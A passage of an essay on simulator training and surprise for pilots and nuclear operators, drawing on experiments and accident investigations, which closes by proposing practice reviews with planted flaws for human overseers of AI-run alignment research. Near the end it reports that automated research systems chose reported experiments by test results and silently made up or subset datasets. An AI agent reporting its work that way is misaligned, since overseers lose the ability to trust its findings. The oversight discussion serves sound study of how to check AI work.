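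This does not contradict the 2018 result, because the researchers deliberately kept surprise out of both kinds of training. Every pilot knew what each exercise would involve, and the two kinds differed only in how the stall began. The pilots were also professionals with previous stall training, so half an hour of practice could change their habits less than it could in an unfamiliar aircraft. The researchers recommend using both methods, with self-induced stalls to teach the cues and sudden handovers to teach quick responses. An instructor could create a sudden handover in an ordinary simulator by having the pilot close their eyes while the aircraft enters the stall.

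The correct response to the ground warning is to climb at once, but 23 of the 40 pilots let the aircraft get so slow that the low-speed alert sounded. Four went on to trigger the stall warning, and two of them, one from each group, hit the ground. Both had just spent half an hour practising stall recovery. They had done most of their flying in aircraft whose computers prevent the pilot from pulling up into a stall, and Landman and colleagues suggest that this background may have confused them. Two pilots are too few to support a general conclusion, but their crashes show that people can fail to use a skill they have just practised when the same danger arises during a different emergency.

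### Related problems, or surprise in general

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, argues that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for each to have a checklist. To prepare pilots for the states without checklists, training might cover families of related problems or try to make pilots better at handling any kind of surprise.

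The 2018 experiment supports training by families. The airport and the combination of faults were new, and nobody had taught the pilots how to land with them, but a pilot who understood uneven power could work out what to do. The experiment offers no real support for a general skill at handling surprises. The faulty airspeed indicator was a control on which the two groups were expected to perform alike, but if practising with unannounced failures had built such a skill, the varied group should have found that fault sooner. This evidence against a general skill is weak, though, because only nine pilots in each group gave usable times, and half an hour of practice may be too little to develop one.

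How to define a family of faults is less obvious. ICAO's evidence-based training groups malfunctions by what they demand of the crew, such as immediate action. Notes from a NASA symposium on emergency training include a similar suggestion to practise with one checklist from each group of similar ones. But the faults in the 2018 experiment involved the same physical mechanism, so what pilots learned from one helped them understand another. An engine fire and a sudden loss of cabin pressure both need immediate action, but practising for one teaches a pilot little about how the other will develop.

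Au's results suggest another useful kind of family, made up of problems that look alike but need different responses. A pilot who practises for an engine fire one year and an engine surge the next may never have to tell them apart. If the instructor mixes them in one session without saying which is coming, the pilot has to look for the cue that distinguishes them.

Variety is also easier to sustain than surprise. Pilots in simulator studies expect something unexpected to happen, as Sharma and Ganuthula note, and the 2017 experiment needed an elaborate cover story that would be unlikely to work twice on the same people. An airline could, however, keep changing the fault, its timing and the conditions from year to year. The varied group in 2018 knew something would fail on every run and still did better in the later test. Pilots may therefore benefit from not knowing which fault is coming,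 even when they know there will be one.

That still leaves out a step that an overseer of automated alignment research has to take: deciding whether anything is wrong at all. The stall recognition test with 40 pilots came closest to including this step, since four of its six situations were not stalls. Most pilots answered correctly, but 22% misjudged a steeply banked aircraft that was not stalling, and 13% misjudged a false alarm in level flight. The task was harder than in normal flight because the researchers had hidden the airspeed, but the pilots were trained professionals looking for one well-known problem within minutes of practising for it.

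## How simulator performance compares with real operations

People in a simulator expect trouble, so researchers have to compare simulator results with records of real events to learn how people respond during ordinary work. A US research programme did this for reactor operators in the early 1980s and found that they generally responded faster and more consistently in the simulator than at the plant. A simulator test therefore probably overstates how well people would respond at work. This does not mean that the operators' training failed, because nobody compared trained operators with untrained ones.

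### Reactor operators in both settings

The programme started from the design question of which safety actions a plant can leave to its operators and which a machine should perform. Under a draft industry standard, the answer depended on how much time an operator would have to act. The designer worked out how long after a fault the plant would reach a safety limit, then subtracted the delay before the first alarm and the time the safety equipment needed to work. If too little time remained for an operator to act reliably, the designer had to automate the action.

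Krois and Haas (1985) reported in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* that little data existed on how fast operators respond to real faults. The programme therefore planned to take most of its figures from simulators and correct them with plant records.

*Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) gives preliminary comparisons of how long operators in simulators and real plants took to make the first correct manual action after something went wrong. Experienced operators were generally quicker in the simulator, and their times varied less. Across all events, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median. At that ratio, if half the crews respond to a fault within two minutes, one crew in twenty might need more than ten.

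Beare and colleagues also separated sudden events from slowly developing ones. At the plants, the median response time was much longer for the slow events, and the times varied much more. There was no such gap in the simulator.

This could be because crews in a simulator expect a fault, so a slight drift in water level may be enough to start them investigating. At the plant, the same drift is one of many small changes, nearly all of them harmless. There are other possible explanations. A slow event gives operators time to check before they act, so some of the longer responses may have been prudent. Instructors have limited simulator time and may make a slow fault develop faster than it would in reality. Beare and colleagues attributed the extreme variability to the circumstances surrounding real events, which the simulator exercises had not reproduced.

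Krois and Haas later found that experienced operators of boiling-water reactors, in which the water boils inside the reactor itself, responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plant records. For pressurised water reactors, by contrast, relatively inexperienced operators took at least as long in the simulator as operators typically did at the plants. The times were more alike when the researchers looked only at records from the plant that the simulator copied. Krois and Haas call these findings suggestive and "certainly not conclusive".

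The programme produced a fairly large body of simulator evidence, testing 24 boiling-water crews on 10 events and 34 pressurised-water crews on 21. The plant evidence is much weaker. Reports of real events often lacked a usable timeline, and misleading titles made relevant reports hard to find. Operators who kept logs by hand typically rounded times to the nearest minute, often wrote them down some time after the event, and may have misremembered them. Rounding could badly distort the time recorded for a 20-second action, but it could hardly make a 5-minute action look like a 30-minute one.

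Even a rough correction factor could change a design decision. Suppose operators have 20 minutes to respond to a fault, and the median crew in the simulator takes 2 minutes. A crew five times slower would still respond in 10 minutes, so the designer might leave the action to people. If real responses take six times as long as simulated ones, the median crew needs 12 minutes and the slow crew needs an hour.

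The standard allowed more time for rare, severe accidents because its drafters expected shock to delay the operators. The simulator results also failed to support this assumption, since response times did not seem to depend on the accident's severity. Shock may matter less than the drafters thought, but it is at least as likely that simulated accidents do not shock operators who are expecting them.

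*Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) gives individual response times for one kind of real event, a relief valve that fails open in a boiling-water reactor. The escaping steam heats a pool of water, and eventually the crew has to shut the reactor down. In 11 of these failures, the crews took between 1 and 50 minutes to shut it down, with a median of 10.

Kozinsky and colleagues compared these times with a computer model of operators that they had built partly from simulator data. They gave the model a version of the failure in which the valve closes again for five minutes before sticking open, and added five minutes to the real times to match. In 1,000 runs, the model's operators finished in 19 to 34 minutes, while the adjusted real times ranged from 6 to 55 minutes.

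The crew that took 50 minutes may not have been slow. In the real event behind the model's scenario, the valve opened for no apparent reason, closed when the operators worked its switch, then opened again and stuck. They shut the reactor down when the pool reached 110°F. A crew whose pool warmed more slowly could reasonably have spent longer trying to close the valve. The times in the plant records therefore reflect both the people and the problems they faced, and a few logged times are not enough to separate the two.

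Speed is an incomplete measure of skill. Crews in the simulator experiments left out about 5% of the actions they should have taken, and Krois and Haas report no apparent relationship between errors and response times. Kozinsky and colleagues concluded that time alone could not show whether a task was suitable for operators.

The researchers also had trouble measuring attention. An observer could see an operator turn a switch but could not be sure when one had failed to check a display. In later experiments the researchers therefore listed some monitoring tasks as "not observable" and judged others by whether the plant went outside its limits. Similarly, if a simulator for overseers of automated alignment research recorded only their final decisions, an instructor would have little idea why an overseer missed a flaw.

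### Why people act differently in a simulator

Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, divide the distortions in simulator results into two kinds. Environmental biases come from physical differences between the simulator and the control room. In the simulator at Ohio State University, for example, the wall displays were too small for operators to read the alarm labels, so they had to scroll through screens at a workstation. Motivational biases arise because people in a simulator know that nothing real is at stake, that someone is watching, or that an accident is probably on its way. A plant can reduce the environmental biases by building a better replica, but even a perfect replica would leave the motivational ones.

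Motivational biases can push results in different directions. Some people become hypervigilant and watch every instrument. In a study of simulated anaesthesia that Shirley and Smidts cite, anaesthetists anticipated a problem in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. Other people become careless because a mistake will hurt nobody. Rewards for good performance can counteract this carelessness but can also make people unnaturally vigilant.

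A crew that correctly guesses the simulated accident in advance will diagnose it sooner than it would at work, but a crew that guesses wrong may ignore signs that contradict its guess. Operators may also follow every step of a procedure because an examiner is present, even if they would skip some steps on an ordinary night shift. A simulator test could then mislead the plant about how its crews use the procedures.

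Hypervigilance fits the short simulator times that Beare and colleagues found. But other biases can slow people down, so multiplying simulator times by six is not a reliable way to predict real ones. The factor probably depends on the crew, the fault and what the crew expects that day.

Instructors can make a simulator session feel more like real work by giving people additional tasks. In the anaesthesia study, participants had to supervise a junior colleague. Shirley and Smidts suggest having reactor operators carry out a routine maintenance procedure before the fault appears, provided the procedure does not affect the later accident. This would also restore some of the ordinary activity that surrounds a real event.

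Researchers tested a way of measuring motivational bias on 30 students in 41 simulator sessions at Ohio State in 2014 and 2015. Some sessions were practice and others were part of the final exam, where the researchers expected students to be less cavalier. Some students faced only accidents they had studied, or close variations on them, while others also faced unfamiliar ones. The 2015 students had more training. The researchers recorded how long students took to recognise and then diagnose each accident, and asked them how real the session felt, how prepared they were, whether they worried about their grades, and which accident they expected.

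They turned the last answer into a score. A student with no expectations would give a 25% chance to each of four possibilities: a broken steam generator tube, a broken steam line, a loss of coolant, and anything else. Suppose a student gives 50% to the tube, 50% to the steam line and nothing to the others, and the tube breaks. The steam line's shift of 25 points above the even split counts as 0.25 of bias against the right answer. The other three shifts, also of 25 points each, favoured the right answer and add up to 0.75. Dividing by 1.5, the largest possible total, gives scores of 0.17 against the right answer and 0.50 for it.

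Shirley and Smidts then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating chains of effects. For example, they could estimate how much an unfamiliar accident changes response times through its effect on what students expect.

The experiment shows that researchers can measure such effects, and it gives other simulator centres a method to copy. Every session took place in a simulator, however, so the experiment cannot measure the gap between simulator and plant. Shirley and Smidts also say that the students are not expected to represent experienced operators. Students had presumably practised more by the time of the exam, so they differed in skill as well as in worry. They answered the questions after the session, when the accident they had just seen could have changed their memory of what they had expected. With only 41 sessions, it is also hard to separate so many influences.

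### How much equally qualified crews differ

Even with perfect records and no bias, a comparison between simulator and plant would depend on which crew was on shift. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that had a different purpose. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran real crews through simulated accidents to test methods of predicting human error. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) combines Halden results with others from a US training simulator. In all, 23 crews of licensed operators from four plants took part.

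In one pair of scenarios, 14 crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a broken tube. The simple version had no other faults. In the complicated version, a steam line broke at the same time and the usual radiation signals were missing. The table gives times in minutes and seconds from the moment the tube broke.

| Step | Simple: average | Simple: slowest crew | Complicated: average | Complicated: slowest crew |
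|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began the procedure for a broken tube | 10:15 | 16:08 | 20:46 | 40:32 |
| Isolated the steam generator | 15:32 | 21:29 | 26:54 | 45:27 |

The researchers had set limits of 20 minutes for the simple version and 25 for the complicated one. On the simple version, the average crew beat the limit by more than four minutes, and the slowest missed it by a minute and a half. On the complicated version, the average time was over the limit, and the slowest crew took more than 18 minutes longer than the average. Crews differed most when the usual cues were missing, much as the 747 pilots handled textbook emergencies well but struggled with unfamiliar versions.

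Small delays early in an accident can also have large consequences. When a plant loses all its feedwater, the crew should shut the reactor down quickly to save the water left in the steam generators. The slowest crew in the combined data took 51 seconds, which left it less than 30 minutes to set up another way of cooling the core, while the fastest crews had about 90 minutes. All of the crews would have passed a test that only checked whether they shut down within a minute.

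In the US study, crews' success varied widely with the scenario. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on four crews from a single plant. All three crews with data for a simple broken tube succeeded. In a scenario that combined a total loss of feedwater with a broken tube, all four crews succeeded at one action, but three failed at another. In a third scenario, in which the plant lost cooling water for important equipment, all four failed the action the researchers scored.

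The researchers set some success criteria more strictly than a normal safety analysis would, so a failure did not mean the crew would have damaged a real reactor. Still, all of these operators held the same kind of licence. Massaiu mentions simulator studies from the late 1980s that recorded no significant deviations in 1,600 opportunities. Taken alone, that would suggest a failure rate below about 1 in 500. Four failures out of four on a harder task suggest that such a rate depends on the test at least as much as on the operators.

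### What recent flying predicts

Some aviation events would allow a more exact comparison than plant logs do. When two aircraft get too close, a collision-avoidance system alerts the pilots to climb or descend, and flight recorders can capture how they respond. Pilots practise for the same alert in simulators, so an airline could compare how often and how quickly they respond correctly in each setting. Rejected takeoffs would suit a comparison of outcomes before and after a training programme. But if fewer aircraft ran off the runway afterwards, better brakes, more reliable engines or new procedures might be part of the reason.

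Researchers have also studied the reverse relationship, whether what pilots do at work predicts how well they fly in a test. Gan and Gan (2026) summarise the main studies in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in simulators and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew a precision approach by hand, following instrument guidance down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

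A long career is therefore a poor substitute for recent practice. Krois and Haas describe two reactor simulator experiments, with 16 and 20 crews, that found no significant difference in overall performance between crews whose supervisors had more experience in that role and those whose supervisors had less. However, all the supervisors had passed the same licensing tests, which probably narrowed the differences between them.

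The studies of pilots don't prove that more practice would make a given pilot better at flying by hand. Nobody assigned the pilots to fly by hand more or less often, and those who were already good at it may have chosen to do it more. An airline could test this by asking a random half of its pilots to fly more approaches by hand for six months and then testing everyone.

Manual flying also involves more than one skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to control the aircraft better than they keep the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern in research on skills in general, with unused cognitive skills fading faster than physical ones. A recency rule that counts landings could therefore protect the more durable skills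 and do less for those that fade sooner, because a pilot can hand-fly just the last few hundred feet of every approach after the automation has done all the planning.

The closest evidence on people whose work is mainly checking comes from real medical practice rather than a simulator. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had started using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. But the study measured performance without the AI, as an unaided check is supposed to, and a drop of about a fifth is large enough to take seriously.

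In 2013 the FAA, citing a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined whether the FAA could tell if this was enough. According to Gan and Gan, the audit found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand, and that it was not well placed to determine how often they flew by hand. The FAA could count a pilot's landings and proficiency checks, but it could not tell which airlines' pilots had too little of the practice that best predicted their skill.

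## What accident investigations say about training

Plant logs and flight data can show how fast people responded to a fault, but seldom why they responded as they did. Accident investigators look for the reason by recovering cockpit recordings, reading the crew's training records and sometimes flying the airline's own exercises. Investigations of one reactor accident and four airline accidents provide good evidence of specific errors and omissions in training, but much weaker evidence that different training would have changed the outcome.

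### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. As the pressure dropped, some of the remaining water boiled, and the operators had to interpret instruments for a system that held a mixture of steam and water. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

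According to NRC's *Task I.A.4*, studies for the NRC after the accident found existing simulators unacceptable in anything but near-normal conditions, with a significant weakness when steam and water were mixed. Even a diligent operator would therefore have had little chance to practise diagnosing such an accident. This does not prove that simulator practice led this crew to misread the water level.

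The NRC issued requirements for simulators in 1981, but a simulator still did not have to match the trainee's plant. In 1983 a federal law directed the agency to set requirements for testing operators on simulators. The NRC then made a simulator part of the operating test.

The NRC's analysts expected better simulators to cut operator error by 30%. They calculated that this would reduce core melts in a pressurised water reactor from 8.2 to 6.9 per 100,000 years of reactor operation. They assumed that 134 reactors would need 62 new simulators, which they estimated would cost the industry about $1 billion to buy and run. The accident had exposed a gap in training, but the analysts had no studies that related operators' error rates to the realism of their simulator training, so the 30% was engineering judgement.

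### American Airlines 587 and a possible case of negative transfer

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 climbing out of New York flew twice through the wake of a large jet ahead of it. After the second encounter, the first officer, who was flying, repeatedly pushed the rudder pedals all the way to one side and then the other for 6.5 seconds. The rudder swings an aircraft's nose left or right. Each reversal made the aircraft slide further sideways, until the force on the tail fin was about twice the greatest load engineers expect in service and the fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

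The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that the wake had not put the aircraft in danger. If the first officer had stopped making control inputs at any point before the fin failed, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

He may have kept going partly because of an exercise he had done four times in the airline's simulator. It was part of a course on recovering from upsets, which American had developed because loss of control had become the leading cause of accidents in large airliners and pilots generally had no training for it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes the exercise. The instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual warnings about its wake. After some light bumps, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other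 way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software disabled the roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. The pilots did not know this, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

The exercise could easily mislead a pilot. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters to a NASA database usually estimated a roll of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60, but the exercise suggested that a wake could turn an A300 on its side. It also suggested that full rudder was harmless, because nothing happened at first when the pilot applied it. On flight 587, the aircraft lurched to the right as soon as the first officer used the controls. He may have blamed the wake and pushed the other way, especially since the simulator had taught him to expect a small roll followed by a violent one in the opposite direction.

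In 2002 six pilots flew the exercise for the investigators, using four prescribed recoveries that ranged from partial roll control with no rudder to full roll control with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every method, so the exercise gave pilots hardly any information about which response was best. The simulator's pedals also moved too far, so full rudder took a much smaller movement in the aircraft than in the simulator. At 240 knots, roughly the speed of flight 587, the aircraft's pedals should stop after 7.9 degrees of travel, but the pilots pushed the simulator's pedals between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

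The NTSB called this negative training, another name for negative transfer. Flight 587 may be the best-documented example in airline flying, but it is still unproved. A captain who flew with the first officer in 1997 remembered him responding to a mild wake with rapid, alternating full rudder and insisting that he had been taught to do this in the course. Investigators found no example of unusual rudder use before he took the course. But he attended the classroom part in March 1997 and did not start the simulator part until November. If the flight took place between the two, the simulator training cannot have caused the habit.

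The classroom teaching was also more careful than his explanation suggests. In a recording of one class, the instructor recommended a little rudder, smoothly applied, and warned that jamming in full rudder was the way to enter a spin. Thousands of other pilots had taken the same course. At 250 knots, the A300-600 had the lightest rudder pedals of the airliners the investigators compared, which made an excessive input easier.

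The board's members disagreed about how much weight to give the training, and nobody had a measurement that could settle the question. The board named the first officer's rudder inputs as the probable cause and listed the rudder design, then the course, as contributing factors. Two of the five members wanted to list the course ahead of the rudder design. They argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and operation until a pilot trained on this course flew it.

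The warnings from before the crash are more persuasive, because hindsight cannot have shaped them. In May 1997 one of American's managers wrote that it was wrong and "exceptionally dangerous" to teach rudder as the main way to control roll when the wings are close to stalling. He added that the simulators did not behave like the aircraft in those conditions and would probably give pilots false confidence. In August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly praised the course but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use rudder first or alone, and it added cautions to its booklet and video.

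After the crash, American stopped presenting the roll as the result of a wake. Instructors now put the simulator into an upset, freeze it while they discuss the situation, and then hand control to the pilot. In 2003 the airline taught all its A300 pilots how the rudder behaves at high speed. In 2004 the industry's guide to upset training added a warning that no situation calls for rapid, full control movements from side to side. The NTSB also suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a plain computer screen, might teach pilots about upsets with less risk of misinforming them.

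### Two explanations of Colgan 3407

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its crew let the speed fall too far. At 131 knots the stick shaker warned of a stall. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. About seven seconds later a device called a stick pusher activated automatically to lower the nose, and he pulled against it. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, judging by the timeline in *A sociotechnical systems analysis of aircraft aerodynamic stall events* (Sturgess, Parnell and colleagues, 2023). All 49 people on board and one on the ground died.

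Airline simulators of the time could not reproduce a full stall, so pilots practised only the approach to one. They had to recover at the first warning by adding power and gently adjusting the nose, without losing altitude as they would when recovering from a real stall. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and senior NTSB investigator, argues in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that this drill explains the crash. He thinks the captain pulled back because he had learned that the goal was to stay level.

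The NTSB (2010), however, found that the captain's inputs were "inconsistent with his training" and consistent with startle and confusion. The NTSB summary of the case lists four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their speed, they broke the rule against unnecessary conversation at low altitude, the captain managed the flight badly, and the airline had inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing. It does not list stall training, although *Loss of Control on Approach* (NTSB, 2010) treats it as a safety issue.

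Cox and the board are partly talking about different things. The drill did not tell pilots to pull back on the controls, so the captain departed from what he had learned. But instructors had graded pilots on altitude for years, and a pilot with no time to think may try to hold altitude and forget the steps of the drill. We cannot tell from the crash which explanation is right, because both predict that a startled captain might pull back. Experiments on surprise give the board some support, since many pilots were slow to push the nose down even though they had just practised or discussed it. However, some of those pilots had probably learned the old drill earlier. Flying's *The Mystery of Colgan 3407* adds another possibility, that the captain had a history of struggling under pressure.

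A crash in December 1996 fits Cox's theory better. The crew of an Airborne Express DC-8 stalled their aircraft on purpose during a test flight over Virginia, then kept the nose high and relied on engine power to recover. All six people on board died. Cox, who knew the pilot in command, says that a senior manager had insisted on this method and that the company's Level B simulator made it look workable. The stall did not surprise the pilots, but pressure from the manager may have mattered as much as anything they learned in the simulator.

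Sturgess and colleagues mapped the events behind the Colgan crash and found contributing factors at the airline and the regulator as well as in the cockpit. They think that blaming the captain hides the causes at the airline and the regulator. This matters for training because pilots do not choose their drills or the pass mark.

After the crash, the board recommended more realistic simulators and practice with unexpected full stalls. The FAA issued guidance in 2012 and the rule on extended envelope training in 2013. Cox says the reforms unequivocally worked for airlines. By his count, stalls caused accidents to four large jets and 16 turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008. He counts no accidents from airline pilots mishandling a stall in more than a decade after 2009, except for a regional jet that stalled in icing just before touchdown in 2014.

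That is a striking change, but it began before the new training did, and airlines had until 2019 to introduce the training. Publicity about the Colgan crash may have made pilots and instructors more careful in the meantime. The earlier count may also include small operators outside the airline rules, and such operators had 17 more stall accidents after 2010. The new training probably helped, since it removed an obvious mistake, but the accident record cannot show how much.

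### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its speed. The autopilot disconnected. Within 11 seconds one of the two co-pilots at the controls said that they had lost the speed readings, but neither connected this main symptom with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

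The crew's training had not lapsed. The table shows the relevant simulator sessions from the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

| Pilot | Unreliable airspeed | Stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 1997 and the 2008–09 training season | 1990, 1997 and 2001 |
| Co-pilot in the left seat | December 2008 | 1998 |
| Co-pilot who was flying | February 2009 | 2004 |

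Both co-pilots had therefore practised for unreliable airspeed, the fault they faced, within the previous six months. But they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). This differs from flying by hand near the ground because a cruising airliner has less speed to spare before it stalls. The captain had last practised a stall at 33,000 feet in 1990, on another type of aircraft, and he had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started.

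The stall warning then misled the crew in a way that a drill ending at the first warning could not have prepared them for. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the aircraft was deep in the stall, the computers rejected the speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Later the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again, and the warning came back. A pilot who did not understand this could well conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

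*Startled* (Ranaudo, 2019) explains that the investigators blamed both the design of the warnings and the way pilots trained for stalls. The investigators thought that startle and the shock of losing the autopilot could account for the excessive control inputs. They could not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the autopilot disconnected abruptly and the co-pilots had never practised flying the aircraft by hand at that height.

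The BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including training, cockpit design, and search and rescue. For training, it called for unexpected situations in the simulator, and Flying reports that the investigators also wanted better simulators and more realistic exercises. Regulators in the United States and Europe later recommended including surprise in upset training, and Sturgess and colleagues note that this became mandatory in 2019. A surprise exercise would have been closer to what happened to the crew than an announced one, but it would not have done much to prepare them for the altitude unless the instructor also set it at 35,000 feet.

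### US Airways 1549

Investigators rarely get to study a success as closely as a crash, but they did after an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds on 15 January 2009, shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at around 3,000 feet. The captain switched on the engine ignition, started the auxiliary power unit (a small engine that generates electricity), took the controls and asked the first officer to run the checklist for a double engine failure. He then landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

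The crew had no checklist written for their situation. The NTSB (2010) found that the one they used was the best in the handbook but did not fully fit, and they ran out of time to finish it. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, both pilots realised that they were flying too slowly for the best chance of restarting an engine and were too low to gain speed by diving. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit before he asked for the checklist, which improved the outcome by securing the aircraft's electrical supply.

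The industry had also not prepared pilots properly for landing on water. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* gives the lack of training and guidance on ditching as one reason for the fuselage damage that made the rear slide-rafts unusable. Another reason was that the FAA had approved the aircraft for ditching without checking whether pilots could meet the assumed touchdown conditions without engine power. A simulator test based on those conditions might have failed pilots for missing a target that nobody had shown to be achievable.

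The investigators credited the survival of everyone on board partly to the pilots' decisions and crew resource management, according to a summary reproduced in RecallCheck's *AIRBUS A320*. They also credited the cabin crew, nearby rescuers, and luck. The aircraft happened to carry slide-rafts for long flights over water, although the rules did not require them.

The finding doesn't show that training in crew resource management was responsible, because it describes how the pilots behaved and not where they learned it. Long experience or a calm temperament could have produced the same decisions. The case does show that a crew can handle an emergency without having rehearsed that particular one, if they can drop tasks that no longer help.

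Based on this lesson, NTSB's *Weehawken, New Jersey* (2010) recommends a checklist for double engine failures at low altitude. It also recommends that airlines include such failures in initial and recurrent simulator training. The training was meant to improve pilots' critical thinking, decisions and workload management. Such training is more useful than drilling pilots to land on one river, but it could easily become another predictable exercise if an airline repeated the same scenario every year.

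### How much a single accident can prove

Accident investigators already know how a flight ended when they look for problems in the crew's training. Every pilot's training record has gaps, so a search after a crash will nearly always find one. To judge whether the gap mattered, investigators also need to know how crews with the same gap performed on other flights.

The Air France 447 investigators had some information about how other crews had handled the same failure. *Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory* (Clewley and Nixon, 2019) notes that at least 13 other A330 and A340 crews, from five airlines, had lost their speed readings to ice in the same way. Four crews did not recognise the event, two mistook it for a different fault, and none of the 13 linked it to the correct response, but none of their flights crashed.

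Missing the procedure was therefore normal and cannot explain the crash by itself. Unlike the other crews, the crew of flight 447 climbed, stalled and did not recover. An airline that looked only at the crash might use its simulator time to help pilots remember the procedure, when practice at holding an airliner steady by hand at high altitude could do more good.

No such comparison exists for the other accidents. The first officer's use of the rudder on flight 587 was not unusual in itself, since pilots had used it in 11 of 33 upsets reported to the NASA database. A proper test of negative transfer would compare pilots who had done American's exercise with similar pilots who had not, but nobody made that comparison. An airline could attempt it with flight-recorder data from routine wake encounters, which are common enough to count.

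Successes are harder to learn from because most leave little record. US Airways 1549 got a full investigation because the plane ditched in a river. If the captain had landed on a runway, far fewer people would have asked what he did well. Training that prevents accidents leaves even less evidence, because a pilot who corrects a falling airspeed in time may have nothing to report.

Investigators also cannot rerun an accident with a differently trained crew. The Colgan captain might have pulled back even if he had practised full stalls the week before. Recommendations for new training are therefore predictions, and the NRC's 30% was unusual mainly because it was a numerical one.

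Accident reports are more reliable when they describe the training itself, because anyone can check whether a simulator can model a mixture of steam and water, whether its controls respond, or whether a syllabus includes manual flying at high altitude. A single case can also refute a general claim, such as that recent practice guarantees pilots will use a procedure. The Air France co-pilots were up to date with the relevant exercise and still did not use the procedure, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

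Some of these gaps would also have been easy to find beforehand. NTSB investigators found the fault in the simulator's rudder pedals by measuring how far the pedals moved in a parked A300 and then in the simulator. American Airlines could have done the same before teaching the exercise.

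## What a simulator for alignment overseers would have to reproduce

American Airlines could measure its simulator against a real aircraft. A company training overseers of automated alignment research would have to measure its simulator against real AI-run studies, and nobody has a full list of what goes wrong in those. The company could probably still use practice studies with planted flaws to test whether overseers catch the kinds of mistake that researchers already recognise, but not whether they would catch kinds that nobody has recognised yet.

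All of this concerns the slow judgement about whether a study supports its conclusion, not the fast halt.

### One day, four studies

Suppose a company gives an overseer one working day to review four studies done by AI agents. Each study comes with a written conclusion, the code, and logs of all the experiments the agents ran, including those they abandoned. The overseer has the usual AI assistant and enough computing power to repeat small experiments. For each study, the overseer must accept the safety claim, reject it, or ask for one more experiment, and write down why. Each study is either sound or contains a known error that the training staff planted. The overseer does not know how many are flawed, and on some days none are.

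In one study, agents claim that a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive users, because the model's honesty score rose by 4 points. The logs show that the agents tried 20 versions of the method and reported the best. If none of the versions had any effect and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of the 20 would still look nearly 4 points better on average, so the improvement could be entirely luck. The overseer should reject the claim or ask for the winning version's score on new questions.

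Another study looks almost the same. Its agents also tried 20 versions, but the study is sound because they picked the winner on one set of questions and reported its score on a separate set. An overseer who has only learned to distrust large numbers of attempts will reject both studies, so a pair like this tests whether overseers understand what went wrong in the flawed one.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out and write up research. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data. Both also sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the ones provided, without saying so in their papers. Neither looked at the test data during training, and the study found no sign that they deliberately picked flattering measures. Training staff who guessed at likely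 flaws might well have planted those last two in a simulator, though the study found neither.

The staff have to score wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted flaw. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did this with AI-written plans and drafts, three with planted errors and two without. It counted accepting a faulty draft as overreliance, and doubting or needlessly correcting a good one as underreliance. Overseers' written reasons matter too, since someone can reject a flawed study for a fault it does not have.

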